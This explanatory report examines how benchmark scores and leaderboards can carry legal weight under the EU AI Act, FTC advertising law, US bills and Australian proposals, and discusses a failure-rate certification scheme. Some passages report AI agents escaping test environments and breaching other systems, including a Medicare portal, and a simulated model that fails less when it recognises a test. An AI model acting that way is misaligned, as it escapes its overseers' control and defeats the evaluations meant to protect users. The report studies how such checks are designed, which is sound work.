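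Confirmation can also justify stronger action by the regulator. Suppose one chatbot in ten fails 8% of cases and the other nine are exactly at the limit. A flagged chatbot then has a 75% chance of being over the limit, which justifies a request for records but not a suspension, which requires 80%. If the chatbot also fails either confirmatory test, the probability rises to about 99%, which is enough for a suspension.

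A second test removes errors due to chance but can repeat errors in the marking. Suppose a chatbot truly fails 4% of cases, and the grader wrongly fails 2% of its good answers. The chatbot's apparent failure rate is 5.9%, and its chance of being flagged in any month rises from about 0.1% to 18%. If the same grader marks the second test, it will make the same mistakes. The regulator should therefore give that test to a different evaluator, as in the Gujarat audits, and have doctors check the failures.

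### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union already gives benchmarks a limited legal role. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful or widely used enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These duties apply to the company that makes the model behind the insurer's chatbot.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which can be judged with benchmarks. The only numerical threshold in the article is for computing power. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

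operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would be over. Developers can calculate this before release and can hardly game it, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The Commission must add benchmarks when necessary to keep the thresholds up to date. It can also designate a model individually. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria for this, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and its number of users. A leaderboard could supply some of this evidence. A model's rank is also relevant, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

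Under the same recital, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the systemic risks that come with them. This is hard to meet, because few public benchmarks have been checked against real harm. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the law, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold, but lets the developer argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission reassesses a designated model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait six months before requesting another reassessment, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The presumption of systemic risk is therefore rebuttable, and it leads to more duties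 rather than a ban. A benchmark threshold would thus give developers a reason to score low, as the classified US cyber benchmark does.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. It sets no pass mark. A developer could use an outside leaderboard's test as part of this work, and the test would carry more legal weight if it became part of an official European standard. Developers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until one exists, they can rely on an approved code of practice or show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

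### From a leaderboard to an EU investigation

The best way for an outside leaderboard to trigger legal action is through the Act's scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert can include information the panel has gathered itself, so the experts are free to use a public score.

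The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. If at least three members ask, the panel's chair can arrange a hearing with outside parties, where a leaderboard's operator could present its results. Sending an alert requires a majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to start an inquiry or close the matter. A bad score on a measure such as the Systemic Risk Index could give officials a reason to start an inquiry, but only after a majority of the panel's experts had found it convincing.

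Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can then run its own tests to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added details that address several weaknesses of ordinary leaderboards:

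- Access can include the model's parameters and everything the developer's own employees can see.
- The Commission can make the developer switch off logging, which keeps secret test questions out of its server records.
- When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months.

The last rule would count against Arena, which sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, even if the developer of the model under investigation had never been a customer. But the rule doesn't automatically exclude such an evaluator, and it covers a much shorter period than the four years that the journal PNAS uses for conflicts of interest.

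If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer offers its own remedy, the Commission may make the offer binding.

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer only if it intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave false information, refused access or ignored a requested measure, so a bad score alone is not enough. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

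Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under a confidentiality agreement. This access would let them examine disputed test answers without showing the questions to the developer. But the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the rules do not specify whether an unpublished test counts as one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

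The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, so a bad score is not enough without evidence of a breach.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

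These investigations would start from incidents rather than scores. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. A leaderboard would probably not have revealed this, because it happened during the companies' own testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, so the first major dispute may be about whether the Act applies at all.

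### Advertised scores in the United States

In the United States, a leaderboard score can already have legal consequences once a company uses it to sell something. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it advertises that tests prove something, it must have tests that do.

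Suppose the insurer advertises its chatbot as "95% accurate" because the underlying model scored 95% on a medical exam. The number is true, but members would reasonably think it describes the help they will get. The insurer would have trouble defending the claim after the Oxford study, in which people using such models identified far fewer conditions than the models did alone. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer for advertising the best score from 27 private variants. The FTC would have to show that the omission misled buyers and that the missing information would have mattered to them.

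The FTC has already brought two cases of this kind. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general text. In December 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, which claimed that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC pointed out that the software was not among the top 100 programs in NIST's public tests. It used a government leaderboard as evidence against an advertisement, although no law gave the leaderboard's ranks legal force. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the agency's arguments.

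This power does not apply to a developer that scores badly but never mentions its score. A first case usually ends in an order to stop making the claim, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The threat of a case therefore does more to keep advertising accurate than to make products safe.

### Bills in Congress and proposals in Australia

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

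| Proposal | What it adds |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models unintentionally do to third parties |

The MONITOR Act would give evaluations the most direct legal effect, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. A regulator with that power would probably want its own tests and use public leaderboards mainly to decide what to examine more closely. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers may release several generations of models in that time.

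Australia's government has proposed mandatory testing for a wider range of products. In September 2024, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out ten proposed "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. One would require organisations to test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Another would require an assessment certifying that they had followed the guardrails. Unlike the FTC's rules, these duties would apply even if a company never advertised a score.

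The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt the guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws. According to Information Age, the government was considering tougher rules again by November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. The 2024 proposal did not specify how much testing would be enough, so a regulator would still have had to choose the tests, the pass marks and the consequences of failing.

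### Certifying a failure rate

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, argues that regulators should not attach legal duties to benchmark scores at all. A score describes a model, while the law needs to govern a particular use of it, including the instructions, tools and human backup around it. The paper proposes that a firm should instead make a claim with four parts: a maximum failure rate, the mix of situations it covers, the level of confidence, and an expiry date. The claim lapses if the firm changes the product, if monitoring detects too many failures, or when the date passes.

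In the paper's main example, the firm has to show with 97.5% confidence that its product fails less than 5% of the time, so it passes a test of 400 cases only with 11 failures or fewer (2.75%). The monthly trigger reverses this burden of proof and flags a chatbot only if it reaches 35 failures in 500 (7%). A chatbot with a true failure rate of 4% would almost never set off the trigger, but it would pass deVadoss's test only about 12% of the time. It makes sense to use the stricter test before a firm puts a risky product on sale and the trigger to decide when to withdraw one.

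The paper then considers how a firm could exploit such a system by describing its users misleadingly. Suppose the insurer's chatbot fails 2% of routine questions and 20% of questions about symptoms. If symptoms make up 20% of real questions, it fails 5.6% overall, but if the insurer declares a share of 10%, the calculated failure rate falls to 3.8%. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix of questions with real traffic and charging the firm a penalty that grows with the difference. In 421 of the paper's 500 simulated cases, the product actually failed more than 5% of the time. Firms got these products approved 46% of the time without a penalty and 0.2% of the time with a large one.

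A model could also behave better when it recognises a test. One proposal would have an auditor choose at random, in advance, which real conversations to examine and publish a cryptographic commitment to that choice, so that nobody can tell which conversations count until afterwards. In the simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% that always recognised tests, and failed 60% less often during them, gained approval 74% of the time without this audit and 0.2% of the time with it.

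A firm that keeps updating and retesting an unacceptable product will eventually pass by luck. deVadoss therefore gives each firm an error budget, which limits the total risk of wrong approvals across all its tests. The paper simulates 24 rounds of testing in which 70% of versions are good, with a 2% failure rate, and the rest have a 5% failure rate, the lowest rate that counts as unacceptable.

| How much of the budget each test may use | Chance of at least one wrong approval | Share of good versions approved |
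|---|---|---|
| Half as much each time | 1% | 21% |
| The same amount each time | 23% | 94% |
| More after each approval, less after each refusal | 34% | 92% |

Halving the amount prevents nearly all wrong approvals, but after about 15 rounds almost no good version can pass. The flexible budget in the last row allows more wrong approvals, though they make up less than 3% of all approvals. deVadoss leaves the choice to policymakers. For the insurer's chatbot, a regulator might accept the flexible budget for small updates and require a stricter one for a new underlying model.

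The firm would declare the version and the mix of users, an independent body would select and mark the cases, and the regulator would set the error budget and decide which groups of users need separate protection. App stores, cloud companies, payment services and insurers could refuse to deal with products that lack a valid record. The paper contrasts this scheme with the EU's assessment of high-risk AI systems, which happens before sale and again after a substantial modification, but has no expiry date or stated level of confidence. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act have postponed those high-risk rules.

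All the paper's evidence comes from simulations, and the design depends on conditions that may be hard to meet. Someone has to judge real conversations afterwards, and a random sample would again contain few emergencies. The auditor would need access to private medical conversations. Large cloud companies also sell AI models, so they would be checking their own customers and competitors. deVadoss acknowledges that who would supervise these companies is still an open question.

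Even if a model's leaderboard score cannot certify the insurer's chatbot, it can help a regulator decide which products to audit first. One model may run inside hundreds of products, and auditing them all takes far longer than testing the model once. If a new version does much worse on a public medical test, the regulator can start by auditing the products that use it. Scores are also useful where legal duties apply to the model itself, as they do under the EU's rules on systemic risk.

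### Local evaluation that people can contest

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) object to who decides what a good answer is, a problem better statistics would not solve. A few wealthy companies and universities create most of the influential benchmarks, many of which test only English and over-represent Western subjects. Developers then build models to do well on them. Other researchers have to compete on terms they did not choose, and users have to trust scores they cannot examine or challenge. If a regulator adopts such a benchmark, these choices gain the force of law.

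Branford and Kraft want regulators to require recurring evaluations for each place and use, and to give the people affected a place to discuss and contest the results. They doubt that public voting is enough, citing other researchers' concern that sites like Arena collect free work for AI companies and leave no room for debate. For the insurer's chatbot, local evaluation might let Vietnamese-speaking members help write the test cases, decide which mistakes matter most, and demand a new test when the chatbot misunderstands them.

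deVadoss's calculations support part of this argument. Suppose that 1% of users belong to a group for which the chatbot fails 15% of the time, while it fails 2% of the time for everyone else. A general test of 400 cases would still approve it 85% of the time, because only about four cases would come from the group. Reliable approval for that group would take 312 of its own cases. If the tester drew cases at random from all users, it would need about 31,200 to get that many.

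The EU's procedures also favour companies. A developer facing a fine can see the file and reply to the findings. If a business that builds on the developer's model, as the insurer does, files a complaint that leads to a case, it can give its views before the Commission closes that case. The July 2026 regulation gives the insurer's members no similar right, even though they receive the advice.

The best reply is that purely local tests would make the law hard to apply fairly. If every city or hospital set its own questions and pass mark, two firms with equally safe chatbots could get different verdicts, and a large developer could cite whichever result it liked best. Small communities would also struggle to pay for hundreds of medically checked cases. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, so the disagreement is partly about how much to standardise.

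A regulator could use the same testing procedure and a common set of emergency cases everywhere, and add local cases written with the people affected. It could report each group's results separately so that a good average doesn't hide a dangerous failure. Patients and community groups could request a retest under the same published rules as companies. The regulator could collect the 312 cases directly from the Vietnamese-speaking members, which is a hundredth of the number of cases a random sample would need.
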